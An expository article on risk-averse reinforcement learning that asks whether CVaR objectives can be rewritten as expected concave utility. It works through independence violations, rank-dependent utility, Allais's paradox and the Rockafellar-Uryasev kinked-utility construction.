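# Can tail-risk objectives be reduced to reshaping the reward with a concave utility?

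## Two ways to make an agent cautious, and three meanings of "reduce"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent is usually trained to maximize its average total reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning changes this objective to give bad outcomes more weight, for uses such as surgery, driving and finance, where one disastrous run can outweigh many good ones.

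There are two common ways to make an agent cautious. One is to pass the total reward through a concave function, as economists have long done with money, and maximise the average of the result. The other is to use a tail-risk objective, which depends only on the worst outcomes. The best known is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst share of outcomes. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call it a gold standard in banking regulation. If a tail-risk objective could be rewritten as the first kind, a designer could get CVaR's kind of caution by changing the reward, and every method built for average reward would still apply. Whether this is possible depends a good deal on what "reduce" means.

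### The return, and what its average leaves out

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent picks an action in its current state, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. A Markovian policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far.

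The return G is the total reward over one run, usually discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Because every step involves chance, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a probability distribution over returns.

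An ordinary agent takes the gamble with the highest expected return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The ordinary agent picks the second because its mean is higher, at 5.5, and would still pick it if the two outcomes were 1,011 and −1,000, which have the same mean. Expectation weights each outcome only by its probability, so, as Godbout and Durand point out, the best policy on average may still end some runs in catastrophe.

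### Concave utility and the entropic risk measure

A concave utility is a function u of the return whose slope falls as the return rises. An extra unit is worth less to an agent that already has a lot, so an agent that maximises E[u(G)] accepts a lower average return in exchange for less spread. With u(x) = √x, the sure 5 has utility 2.24 and the gamble has expected utility 1.66, so the agent now takes the sure 5.

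Utilities have no natural unit, so it helps to convert them back into returns. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure return that the agent finds as good as the gamble. For the square-root agent it is 1.66 squared, or 2.75, so the agent would swap a gamble with a mean of 5.5 for any sure amount above 2.75.

One utility function has a special place in this literature, the exponential, u(x) = (1 − exp(−λx))/λ with λ > 0. Setting u(c) equal to E[u(G)] and solving for c gives its certainty equivalent,

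−(1/λ) log E[exp(−λG)].

This is the entropic risk measure, which Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) derive the same way in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. At λ = 0.01 the gamble above is worth 5.35, so the agent still prefers it to the sure 5. At λ = 0.1 it is worth 4.06, so the agent declines it. The measure approaches the mean as λ goes to zero and the worst possible outcome as λ goes to infinity. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) states both limits.

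With an exponential utility, the agent's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much reward it already has. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) notes that only the exponential utility has this property, up to a change of scale and origin. The square root does not have it. If we add 100 to every outcome, the choice is between a sure 105 and an even chance of 111 or 100. The square-root agent's certainty equivalent for the gamble is now 105.43, so it takes the gamble it refused before. Such an agent has to know how much reward it has collected before it can tell whether a risk is worth taking.

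### VaR and CVaR

Tail-risk measures start from a level α between 0 and 1, the share of outcomes that counts as the tail. Value-at-risk at level α, or VaR, is the α-quantile of the return: the smallest number z for which the chance of a return of z or less is at least α. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes. In symbols,

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(G) du.

At α = 1, the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α falls towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst case.

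Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, study a policy whose return is −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09 and 2 with probability 0.9. At α = 0.1, VaR is 1, because the chance of a return of 1 or less is exactly 0.1. The worst tenth consists of the −2 and all of the 1s, so CVaR is (0.01 × −2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 0.7. If the worst outcome were −2,000 instead of −2, VaR would stay at 1, because it marks only where the tail begins, while CVaR would drop to −199.1. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, recommend CVaR partly because it reflects dangers beyond VaR.

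Many texts define CVaR as the mean of the outcomes at or below VaR, which is right for continuous returns but can be wrong for discrete ones. At α = 0.05 in the example, VaR is still 1, and the mean of all outcomes at or below 1 is still 0.7. But those outcomes have a total probability of 0.1, twice α. The worst 5% includes all of the probability of −2 but only part of the probability of 1, so CVaR, as defined by the integral above, is (0.01 × −2 + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 0.4.

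For the gamble between 11 and 0, CVaR is 0 at any level up to 0.5, and would be even if the prize were a million. A CVaR agent prefers the gamble to a sure 5 only at levels above about 0.92, where the average includes enough of the prize.

### Conventions that differ from paper to paper

CVaR came into use through finance, where the random quantity is usually a loss. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) therefore minimise it in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, whereas a reinforcement learner maximises the CVaR of its returns. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, keep the loss version and write −CVaR(−Z) for a reward Z. Some papers also label the worst tenth of outcomes 0.9 where others write 0.1. With losses and the 0.9 label, the 0.7 computed above would appear as a CVaR of −0.7 at level 0.9.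 CVaR is also called average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk, expected shortfall and superquantile. Bahrami and colleagues note that the literature has not settled on the sign of the entropic measure's parameter. Below, CVaR is always of returns, so higher is better, and α is the size of the tail.

Risk measures also differ in where in the run they apply. A static measure applies once, to the total return. A recursive (or nested) measure applies at every step to the value of the remaining return, and the two can disagree badly. Gagne and Dayan construct a problem in which an agent with nested CVaR at α = 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. Lee and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the rewards of single steps, weighted by how often the policy visits them. The reduction question below concerns static CVaR.

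### Changing the reward on purpose, and changing it harmlessly

One way to make an agent cautious is to reshape its reward, which means replacing the reward function with another so that different policies come out best. The term "reward shaping", by contrast, often refers to adding small bonuses along the way to speed up learning, in the hope that the best policy stays the same.

That hope can fail. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The slides are based on Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which shows which bonuses are safe. If each state s has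 a potential Φ(s), something like a height, then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Without more knowledge of the environment, any change other than this or multiplying the reward by a positive constant may alter the best policy.

This is because the added terms cancel along the way. Over a full run they sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whichever route the agent takes. If the starting state is fixed, potential-based shaping therefore shifts every policy's return distribution by the same constant, so it cannot turn an ordinary agent into a cautious one. It also doesn't change the choices of a CVaR or entropic agent, because adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to both measures, as *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out. It could change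 the choices of the square-root agent, which chose differently when every outcome rose by 100. Making an agent cautious requires the other kind of change, which alters which policies are best.

### Three senses of "reduce"

**The same ranking of all gambles.** In the strictest sense, CVaR reduces to a concave utility if there is a single function u such that, for every pair of return distributions X and Y, CVaR_α(X) ≥ CVaR_α(Y) exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)]. The entropic risk measure meets this condition because it is the certainty equivalent of a utility function and so ranks gambles as that utility does. CVaR fails it for every α strictly between 0 and 1 because it violates the independence axiom, which every expected-utility agent obeys. Under this axiom, if X is preferred to Y, then for any Z and any probability p > 0, a gamble that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise is preferred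 to one that yields Y with probability p and Z otherwise.

**The same best policies in one problem.** Here the environment and the level α are fixed first, and the utility function may depend on both, which is a much weaker requirement. Gagne and Dayan compare the policy in the worked example with another that returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 2 with probability 0.9. CVaR at α = 0.1 favours the first, by 0.7 to 0. So does the plain mean, by 1.87 to 1.8. If these were the only two policies available, the utility u(x) = x could replace CVaR, but the same u disagrees with CVaR when the choice is between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 11. Agreement on one problem is therefore weak evidence about any other. For problems in general, the answer in this sense is close to yes. A utility with a single kink, steep below it and flat above, leads to a best CVaR policy if the kink is in the right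 place for that problem, though ties cause some trouble.

The third sense of "reduce", writing the objective as an ordinary reward at each step, applies to both kinds of caution. Standard algorithms take a reward for each state and action and add the rewards up, rather than taking a utility of the total return as input. Applying a concave function to each reward and adding the results is not the same as applying it to the total. With rewards of 9 and 16, the square root of the total is 5, while the square roots of the rewards add up to 7. So a designer who is content with a concave utility still has to ask whether it can be written as a per-step reward.

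It also matters what "write" means, and Skalse and Abate consider two readings. On the weaker one, a reward expresses a task if the desired policy is optimal under it. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward, so this reading makes the question rather trivial. They prefer to require that the reward rank all policies correctly, because in a complex environment the learner will rarely find the best policy and needs the reward to guide it correctly among the others.

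In the third sense, the answer depends on what the state includes. If the state is unchanged, the answer is generally no, for concave utilities as well as for CVaR. If the state also includes a record of the reward collected so far, the answer changes. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a record to solve both CVaR and entropic problems with algorithms built for expected reward. The method must also search for the right starting value of the record, which an ordinary expected-reward problem does not require. Papers on algorithms tend to use "reduction" in roughly this sense, and such a reduction can exist even when the answer in the first sense is an unqualified no.

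## Why no utility function ranks gambles as CVaR does

A reduction in the strictest sense needs a single utility function that ranks every pair of gambles as CVaR does. Three small gambles show that no such function exists.

### A coin toss that reverses the choice

With α at 0.5, CVaR is the average over the worst half of outcomes. Let X be a sure return of 1, Y a return of 0 or 3 with equal chance, and Z a sure return of 10. X has a CVaR of 1, and Y has a CVaR of 0 because its worst half is the 0 outcome, so an agent that maximizes CVaR picks X over Y.

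Now a fair coin toss decides whether the agent gets Z or whichever of X and Y it has picked. With X, the return is 1 or 10 with equal chance. The worst half is all 1s, so CVaR is still 1. With Y, the return is 0 with probability 0.25, 3 with probability 0.25 and 10 with probability 0.5. The worst half now contains the 3 as well as the 0, so CVaR is 1.5. The agent now picks Y, although the coin toss adds the same chance of Z to both options.

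The independence axiom forbids this reversal, and no utility function can reproduce it. If the expected value of some u matched both choices, then

u(1) > ½u(0) + ½u(3), from the choice without the coin, and

½u(1) + ½u(10) < ¼u(0) + ¼u(3) + ½u(10), from the choice with it.

Subtracting ½u(10) from both sides of the lower line and doubling the result gives u(1) < ½u(0) + ½u(3), which contradicts the upper line. The contradiction doesn't depend on the shape of u, so it rules out convex and kinked utilities as well as smoothly concave ones.

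Similar reversals occur at every level α strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent faces a gamble with probability p, where p is at least α, and otherwise receives a prize better than anything in the gamble. The worst α share of all outcomes then lies inside the gamble and makes up the worst α/p share of it, so the CVaR of this mixture at level α equals the CVaR of the gamble alone at level α/p. When p equals α, that level is 1, and the CVaR is the gamble's mean. Any two gambles that CVaR at level α and the mean rank in opposite orders therefore produce a reversal. At α = 0.05, the agent prefers a sure 1 to a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.05 and 2 otherwise. If it faces its chosen option only 5% of the time and receives 10 the rest of the time, it prefers the gamble, because the CVaR is 1.9 with the gamble and 1 with the sure payment.

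A good prize elsewhere thus makes a CVaR agent take more risk, while a bad one can make it indifferent. If Z is a loss of 10 instead of a gain, losses of 10 fill the worst half whichever gamble the agent picks, so both options have a CVaR of −10. This also violates independence, which requires a strict preference for X over Y to stay strict after each is mixed with Z.

### Why independence decides the matter

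Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that any ranking of gambles that meets a few conditions matches that of some expected-utility agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four conditions. The ranking must compare every pair of gambles (completeness). If it places A above B and B above C, it must place A above C (transitivity). If B lies between A and C, some mix of A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). The fourth condition is independence. CVaR meets the first three, because it gives each gamble a single number that changes continuously with the probabilities, but it fails independence.

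*Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2012) proves the theorem geometrically. It treats each gamble as a point and a mix of two gambles as a point on the line between them. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so it changes at a constant rate along any such line.

CVaR does not change linearly as one gamble is mixed with another. Street (2009), in *On the Conditional Value-at-Risk Probability-dependent Utility Function*, takes a bad gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.01, and a good one with these probabilities swapped. At α = 0.05, the bad gamble has a CVaR of 10 and the good one a CVaR of 82. As the share of the good gamble in the mix grows from zero, CVaR stays at exactly 10 until that share reaches about 96%, then rises to 82. An expected-utility agent that is indifferent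 between some of these mixes must be indifferent between all of them, so no utility function can reproduce CVaR's ranking.

The entropic risk measure passes the same test. It depends on a gamble only through E[exp(−λG)], where lower is better, and this is an ordinary expected value. After the coin toss it equals

½E[exp(−λX)] + ½exp(−10λ) with X, and ½E[exp(−λY)] + ½exp(−10λ) with Y.

The last term is the same in both, so the order cannot change. At λ = 1, the measure gives 1 for X and 0.64 for Y. After the coin toss, it gives 1.69 for X and 1.34 for Y. A less cautious agent with λ = 0.1 prefers Y, by 1.39 to 1, and still prefers it after the toss, by 4.79 to 4.52. The logarithm outside the expectation preserves the order.

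We can also rule out a utility function for CVaR without mixing gambles. Adding a constant to every outcome doesn't change a CVaR agent's choices, and the only utility functions with this property are the exponential and its limiting case, the mean. Doubling every outcome doubles CVaR, as Street notes, so it doesn't change the agent's choices either. But for an exponential agent, doubling the outcomes has the same effect as doubling λ, which can change its choices. Only the mean remains, and it ranks Y above X.

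### Weights that depend on rank

CVaR belongs to a broader family of valuations, in which an outcome's weight need not equal its probability. Researchers first tried the obvious way to build such a valuation, which is to replace each probability p with a weight w(p). But suppose that w(1) = 1 and w(0.5) = 0.4. An even chance of 10 or 9.9 is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 9.9 = 7.96, so the agent prefers a sure 8, even though 8 is less than either outcome. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't help. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) shows that w(p) must then equal p, which reduces the model to expected utility.

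*A theory of anticipated utility* (Quiggin, 1982) avoided the problem by letting an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. Diecidue and Wakker give the example of a pessimist who faces equal chances of 10, 20 and 30. The pessimist might weight the 10 by 1/2, the 20 by 1/3 and the 30 by 1/6. With linear utility, the gamble is then valued at 16.7 instead of its mean of 20. If 0 replaces the 20, the 10 loses weight because it is no longer the worst outcome, although its probability is still one third.

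To state the rule in general, list the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Choose a function w that never falls and runs from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The weight of outcome xⱼ is

w(p₁ + … + pⱼ) − w(p₁ + … + pⱼ₋₁),

and the value of the gamble is the sum of these weights times the utilities u(xⱼ). Expected utility is the case w(p) = p. CVaR is the case

u(x) = x and w(p) = min(p/α, 1).

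This w rises with slope 1/α until the cumulative probability reaches α and is flat after that, so it weights probability inside the tail by 1/α and gives probability above the tail no weight. VaR fits the same formula with a w that jumps from 0 to 1 at α. Laeven and Stadje (2023) note in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* that weighting functions of this general kind cover both measures.

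The preference reverses because the coin toss changes the relative weights of 0 and 3. In Y alone, the 0 has weight w(0.5) = 1 and the 3 has weight 0. After the toss, the 0 has weight w(0.25) = 0.5 and the 3 has weight w(0.5) − w(0.25) = 0.5. The toss halves the probability of a 3 but raises its weight from 0 to 0.5, because there is now a 0.5 probability of an outcome better than 3. For an expected-utility agent, the toss would halve both weights and leave their ratio unchanged.

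CVaR uses the return itself as its utility, so all of its risk aversion comes from w. Rank-dependent models with this feature make up the dual theory, which Yaari proposed in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987). In expected utility, a single curve describes both how much an agent values extra wealth and how much it dislikes risk. Laeven and Stadje quote Yaari's complaint that these two attitudes are "horses of different colors". With a CVaR objective, a designer can value each extra unit of return equally and still be very cautious, which a concave utility doesn't allow.

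Unequal weights need not come from a mistake about the odds. Diecidue and Wakker distinguish a pessimist who wrongly believes that bad events happen more often from one who knows the odds and decides that bad outcomes deserve more attention. The CVaR objective fits the second description, because the designer computes it from the same probabilities as the mean. There is also little doubt about the model's mathematics. Other economists questioned parts of Quiggin's derivation, and *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994) settled those questions with a small change to the axioms.

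### Buchak's normative version

Quiggin meant his theory to describe how people choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak uses the same formula for a claim about rationality, in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her theory is called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

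u(x₁) + r(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(Pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)),

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. With r(p) = p, this is expected utility. With r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it.

Buchak objects that expected utility leaves no room for caring about what she calls global properties of a gamble. *Risk and Tradeoffs* (Buchak, 2012) gives the minimum as an example. An expected-utility agent evaluates each outcome separately and averages the results, so the worst case has no influence beyond its own probability and utility. Buchak thinks a rational agent may care about it more than that, so Buchak (2017) treats the attitude to risk as a third component of decision-making, beside utilities and probabilities.

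The X, Y and Z gambles also produce a reversal under an objective other than CVaR. An agent with u(x) = x and r(p) = p² values X at 1 and Y at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it prefers X. When the coin toss is added, it values the option with X at 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25 and the option with Y at 0.5625 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 ≈ 3.44, so it switches to Y.

CVaR falls just outside Buchak's theory. As Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Buchak requires r to be strictly increasing, because any improvement in a possible outcome should count for something. For CVaR, r is zero for every probability up to 1 − α. Raising the 3 in Y to a million leaves CVaR at 0, so a CVaR agent has no reason to take the improvement even if it would give up nothing for it. Buchak considers relaxing the requirement to admit the rule of maximizing the worst outcome, which CVaR approaches as α falls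 to 0. But she notes that this would mean giving up her view of decision theory as reasoning from ends to means.

A small amendment brings CVaR inside. Street studies the blend

λ·CVaR + (1 − λ)·mean

with a weight λ between 0 and 1 (not the λ of the entropic measure). He argues that an agent choosing between two gambles with the same CVaR should take the one with the higher mean. Any positive weight on the mean makes r strictly increasing, so the blend meets Buchak's condition. It still violates independence. With equal weights and α = 0.5, X beats Y by 1 to 0.75, and after the coin toss Y wins by 3.63 to 3.25. Adding some of the mean to the objective therefore answers the complaint about ignored improvements but does not turn the objective into a utility.

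### The part of independence that survives

CVaR does obey a weaker form of the axiom. We can see which form by changing the coin toss so that both options pay some amount c on heads instead of 10.

| Return on heads, c | CVaR with X on tails | CVaR with Y on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

For an expected-utility agent, c could not affect the choice, because ½u(c) appears on both sides. For the CVaR agent, c makes no difference as long as it is at least 3, because heads is then the best result under either option. Once c drops below 3, winning 3 in Y becomes better than heads, so the ranks change and so do the weights. The two options tie at c = 2, and just below that the agent prefers X.

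Two gambles are comonotonic if they never rank two events in opposite orders by payoff. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, if two options pay the same in some event, the amount they pay there should not affect the choice between them. Chew and Wakker restrict this principle to comonotonic gambles, and the restricted version is called comonotonic independence. In the table, changing c from 10 to 3 keeps the events in the same order, so under comonotonic independence it cannot reverse the choice. Changing c from 10 to 1 alters the order, so the restricted principle no longer applies.

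According to *Comonotonic Independence* (Wakker, Erev and Weber, 1994), the only essential difference between the axioms of expected utility and rank-dependent utility is that the first theory uses the full axiom and the second uses the restricted one. So moving from a concave utility to CVaR preserves much of the structure. The agent still ignores a shared part of two options whenever changing it leaves the ranks unchanged.

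Yaari's theory adds a condition on mixing payments instead of probabilities, and CVaR meets this condition too. If two gambles are comonotonic, the CVaR of their sum is the sum of their CVaRs. Suppose one gamble pays 3 on heads and nothing on tails, and a second pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. At α = 0.5, each has a CVaR of 0, and so does their sum. If the second gamble pays its 10 on tails instead, the two are not comonotonic. Each still has a CVaR of 0, but their sum has a CVaR of 3 because the gambles hedge each other and together always pay at least 3.

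### Allais's choices

The best-known objection to independence has the same structure as the table above. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, presents them as lotteries in which a number drawn at random from 1 to 100 determines the prize. The prizes below are in millions of dollars, and the lottery labels are Street's.

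| Lottery | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most people prefer B to A and C to D. A and B pay the same on numbers 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the first eleven numbers, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. In each pair, one lottery pays 1 on all eleven, and the other pays 0 on the first and 5 on the next ten. An expected-utility agent that prefers B to A must therefore prefer D to C, whatever its utility function.

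Street finds that CVaR doesn't explain the popular pattern. At any level between 0 and 0.89, CVaR ranks B above A but ties C with D, because the worst 89% of outcomes in both C and D are all zeros. At higher levels, the agent switches from B to A and from D to C at the same α, about 0.90. So CVaR violates independence in Allais's setting, but it does so by producing a tie where most people have a definite preference. Diecidue and Wakker report that people often give extra weight to the best outcomes as well as the worst, whereas CVaR gives the best outcomes no weight.

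Blending CVaR with the mean works better than CVaR alone. With a 2% tail and equal weights, Street values A at 0.945, B at 1, C at 0.25 and D at 0.055. The mean breaks the tie between C and D, and the CVaR term keeps B ranked above A.

None of this shows that violating independence is wise. Ahmed remarks that people's departures from Savage's theory may be irrelevant to what they ought to choose. Rank dependence also has a mixed record as a description of how people choose. Wakker and colleagues tested the full independence axiom against the weaker comonotonic one on a wider range of choices than the classical examples. Contrary to their expectation, the weaker axiom did no better. The case for CVaR as an objective has to rest on what a designer wants from the agent. One objection to CVaR is that an outsider could exploit the reversal through trades built on gambles such as X, Y and Z.

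### Putting the risk into the outcome

Defenders of expected utility can also reply that the agent doesn't violate independence. The axiom compares gambles over outcomes, and so far each outcome has been just a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most contemporary authors count any fact that matters to the agent as part of the outcome, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, likewise defines a final outcome as one that "captures everything that the agent cares about". If the agent cares about the risk it took, a return of 1 with no risk and a return of 1 after a coin toss are different outcomes. The gambles after the toss are then no longer mixes of X, Y and Z, so the axiom does not link the two choices. Broome (1991), Pettigrew (2015) and Stefánsson and Bradley have defended versions of this approach.

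For a person, it can be plausible to count regret as part of the outcome. Someone who turns down a sure million and then receives nothing may feel regret, which is as real as the money. An expected-utility agent that dislikes regret can prefer B to A and C to D without inconsistency.

For CVaR, the re-description is possible and Street's formula shows exactly what it looks like. Let F be the probability distribution of the return and let z be its VaR at level α. Define the utility of a return x, received from a gamble with distribution F, as

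U(x, F) = z − (1/α) max(z − x, 0).

For every gamble, the expected value of U is the CVaR. In Y alone, z is 0, so a return of 3 has a utility of 0. In the coin toss with Y, z is 3, so a return of 3 has a utility of 3 and a return of 0 has a utility of −3. Street points out that U is not a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because it depends on the probabilities. The re-description makes U one by counting F as part of the outcome.

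But the same method works for any preference. Take any rule V that assigns a number to each distribution, and give every outcome of a gamble with distribution F the utility V(F). The gamble's expected utility is then V(F), so an agent that follows V maximizes expected utility. This holds even if V gives a high score to every gamble that could pay exactly 7 and a low score to all others. If that agent counts as an expected-utility maximizer, we learn nothing about CVaR agents by showing that they do too.

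Broome restricts re-description by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out the agent that likes sevens, but the dispute is then over what counts as a good reason for such a preference. According to the review of *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Buchak rejects re-description as a way of handling risk aversion. An agent may care about the spread or the minimum of a gamble without feeling regret or anxiety afterwards, so there is nothing extra to describe in any single outcome.

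Including the gamble in the description of an outcome also makes it hard to apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires preferences over all mixes of outcomes, including each outcome for certain. If one outcome is "3, from an even gamble between 0 and 3", the agent must rank getting that outcome for certain. That option can't exist, because a certain outcome doesn't come from an even gamble.

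Even if we accept the reply, it does not give a designer what the reduction was supposed to provide. An ordinary reward depends on what happens in the run, such as the current state and action. U also depends on F, the policy's whole distribution of returns, which includes runs that never took place. Suppose two policies both play Y if a coin lands tails, but on heads the first collects 10 and the second collects 0. At α = 0.5, the first policy has a VaR of 3 and the second a VaR of 0. If the coin lands tails and the return is 3, both policies have taken the same actions and received the same rewards, yet U is 3 for the first and 0 for the second. Adding a record of past rewards to the state would not help, because the difference lies in what the policy would have done on heads. The reward would also keep changing during training, because F changes when the policy does.

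But U depends on F only through a single number, z. For one fixed environment and one best policy, z is also fixed, so a designer who knew it in advance could write it into an ordinary utility function.

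## Finding the best CVaR policy with a kinked utility

A designer can't know the VaR of the best policy's return before finding that policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev got around this in 2000 by treating that VaR as an unknown number b and choosing it together with the policy. With b in place of the VaR, Street's formula becomes

u_b(x) = b − (1/α) max(b − x, 0).

For any fixed b, this is an ordinary utility function of the return. It has slope 1/α below b and is flat above, so it is concave with a single kink. We can think of b as a target. An agent that meets or exceeds the target gets utility b, and one that falls short loses 1/α for each unit of shortfall. At α = 0.05, missing the target by 1 lowers the utility by 20.

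### CVaR as a maximum over kinks

The formula is

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of E[u_b(G)],

and b = VaR_α(G) attains the maximum. Rockafellar and Uryasev state it for losses and, for simplicity, assume a continuous distribution. Their 2002 paper covers general distributions, including those built from a finite number of scenarios. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give the version for returns.

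To see why VaR is the right place for the kink, suppose we raise the target b by a small amount ε. This adds ε in every outcome, but it also increases the shortfall by ε in each outcome below b, which subtracts ε/α. The expected net gain is ε(1 − P(G < b)/α). This is positive while the chance of falling short is less than α and negative once it exceeds α, so the best b is the α-quantile.

A proof takes two steps. The average shortfall is

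E[max(b − G, 0)] = ∫₀¹ max(b − VaR_u(G), 0) du.

Dropping the part of the integral above α and replacing the maximum by b − VaR_u(G) in the rest cannot increase the integral. The average shortfall is therefore at least αb − α·CVaR_α(G). Substituting this into the definition of u_b gives E[u_b(G)] ≤ CVaR_α(G) for every b. When b = VaR_α(G), quantiles below level α are at most b and those above it are at least b, so neither step changes the integral and the two sides are equal.

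Gagne and Dayan's gamble returns −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09 and 2 otherwise. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.7. The expected utility is −0.2 with a kink at 0, 0.7 with a kink anywhere from 1 to 2, and −8.3 with a kink at 3. Every kink from 1 to 2 gives the same value because the chance of a return of 1 or less is exactly α. VaR as defined here is the lower end of this interval, 1, while Hau and colleagues define it as the upper end, 2. The CVaR is the same under both definitions.

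### The same best policy, apart from ties

Fix an environment and a level α. Let C be the highest CVaR that any policy achieves, let π* be a policy that achieves it, and let b* be the VaR of π*'s return.

Then π* is also a best policy for the utility u_b*. Its expected utility is C because b* is the VaR of π*. Any other policy's expected utility is at most its CVaR, which is at most C.

Conversely, every best policy for u_b* has the highest CVaR. Such a policy does at least as well as π* under u_b*, so its expected utility is at least C. Its CVaR is at least as high as its expected utility, and no policy has a CVaR above C, so its CVaR is exactly C.

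If only one policy achieves C, then CVaR and u_b* have the same best policy. If several policies tie, CVaR and u_b* still have the same best policies as long as b* maximizes the expected utility for each of them. Otherwise, their best policies can differ. For example, at α = 0.5, a sure return of 1 has a CVaR of 1, and so does a gamble that returns −1 with probability 0.25 and 3 with probability 0.75. With the kink at 1, the expected utility is 1 for the sure return and 0 for the gamble. With the kink at 3, it is −1 for the sure return and 1 for the gamble, so only one of the two best policies is optimal under each kink.

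A different utility function could make the two options tie, but an expected-utility agent that is indifferent between them is also indifferent to tossing a coin to decide, and the coin toss has a CVaR of only 0.5. So if the agent may randomize, no utility function has exactly the same best policies as CVaR in this problem. This doesn't matter to a designer who needs just one good policy, because any policy that maximizes the expected kinked utility has the highest CVaR.

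The utility is only guaranteed to agree with CVaR on which policies are best. Suppose the agent can choose a sure 1, a sure 0.5, or a gamble that returns −1.2 with probability 0.25 and 3 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the sure 1 is best, so the kink is at 1. The gamble has a CVaR of 0.9 but an expected utility of −0.1, while the sure 0.5 has an expected utility of 0. The utility therefore ranks the two inferior options in the wrong order and fails the stricter reading that Skalse and Abate prefer, where a reward must rank all policies correctly. An imperfect learner can still rely on the utility, because a policy whose expected utility under u_b* is within 0.1 of the maximum also has a CVaR within 0.1 of the maximum, by the same inequality as in the proof.

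### The kink moves from 1 to 3

CVaR at α = 0.5 ranks a sure 1 above an even chance of 0 or 3. The ranking reverses if each option has a 50% chance of being replaced by 10. The kinked utilities reproduce both rankings, but with a different kink for each.

| Option | CVaR | Expected utility, kink at 1 | Expected utility, kink at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X or Z, by coin toss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
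| Y or Z, by coin toss | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Between X and Y, the best option is X, whose VaR is 1. With the utility's kink at 1, a return of 0 is worth −1 and a return of 3 is worth 1, so Y is worth 0, less than X's 1. Between the two coin tosses, the one with Y is best, and its VaR is 3. With the kink at 3, returns of 0 and 1 are worth −3 and −1, and returns of 3 and 10 are both worth 3. The toss with Y is therefore worth 1.5, and the toss with X is worth 1.

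Neither utility can reproduce the CVaR agent's choices in both menus, because expected-utility preferences satisfy independence. An expected-utility agent chooses X in both menus if the kink is strictly between 0 and 2, and Y in both if it is above 2. The CVaR agent switches between X and Y when the menu changes, so matching it requires moving the kink from one range to the other.

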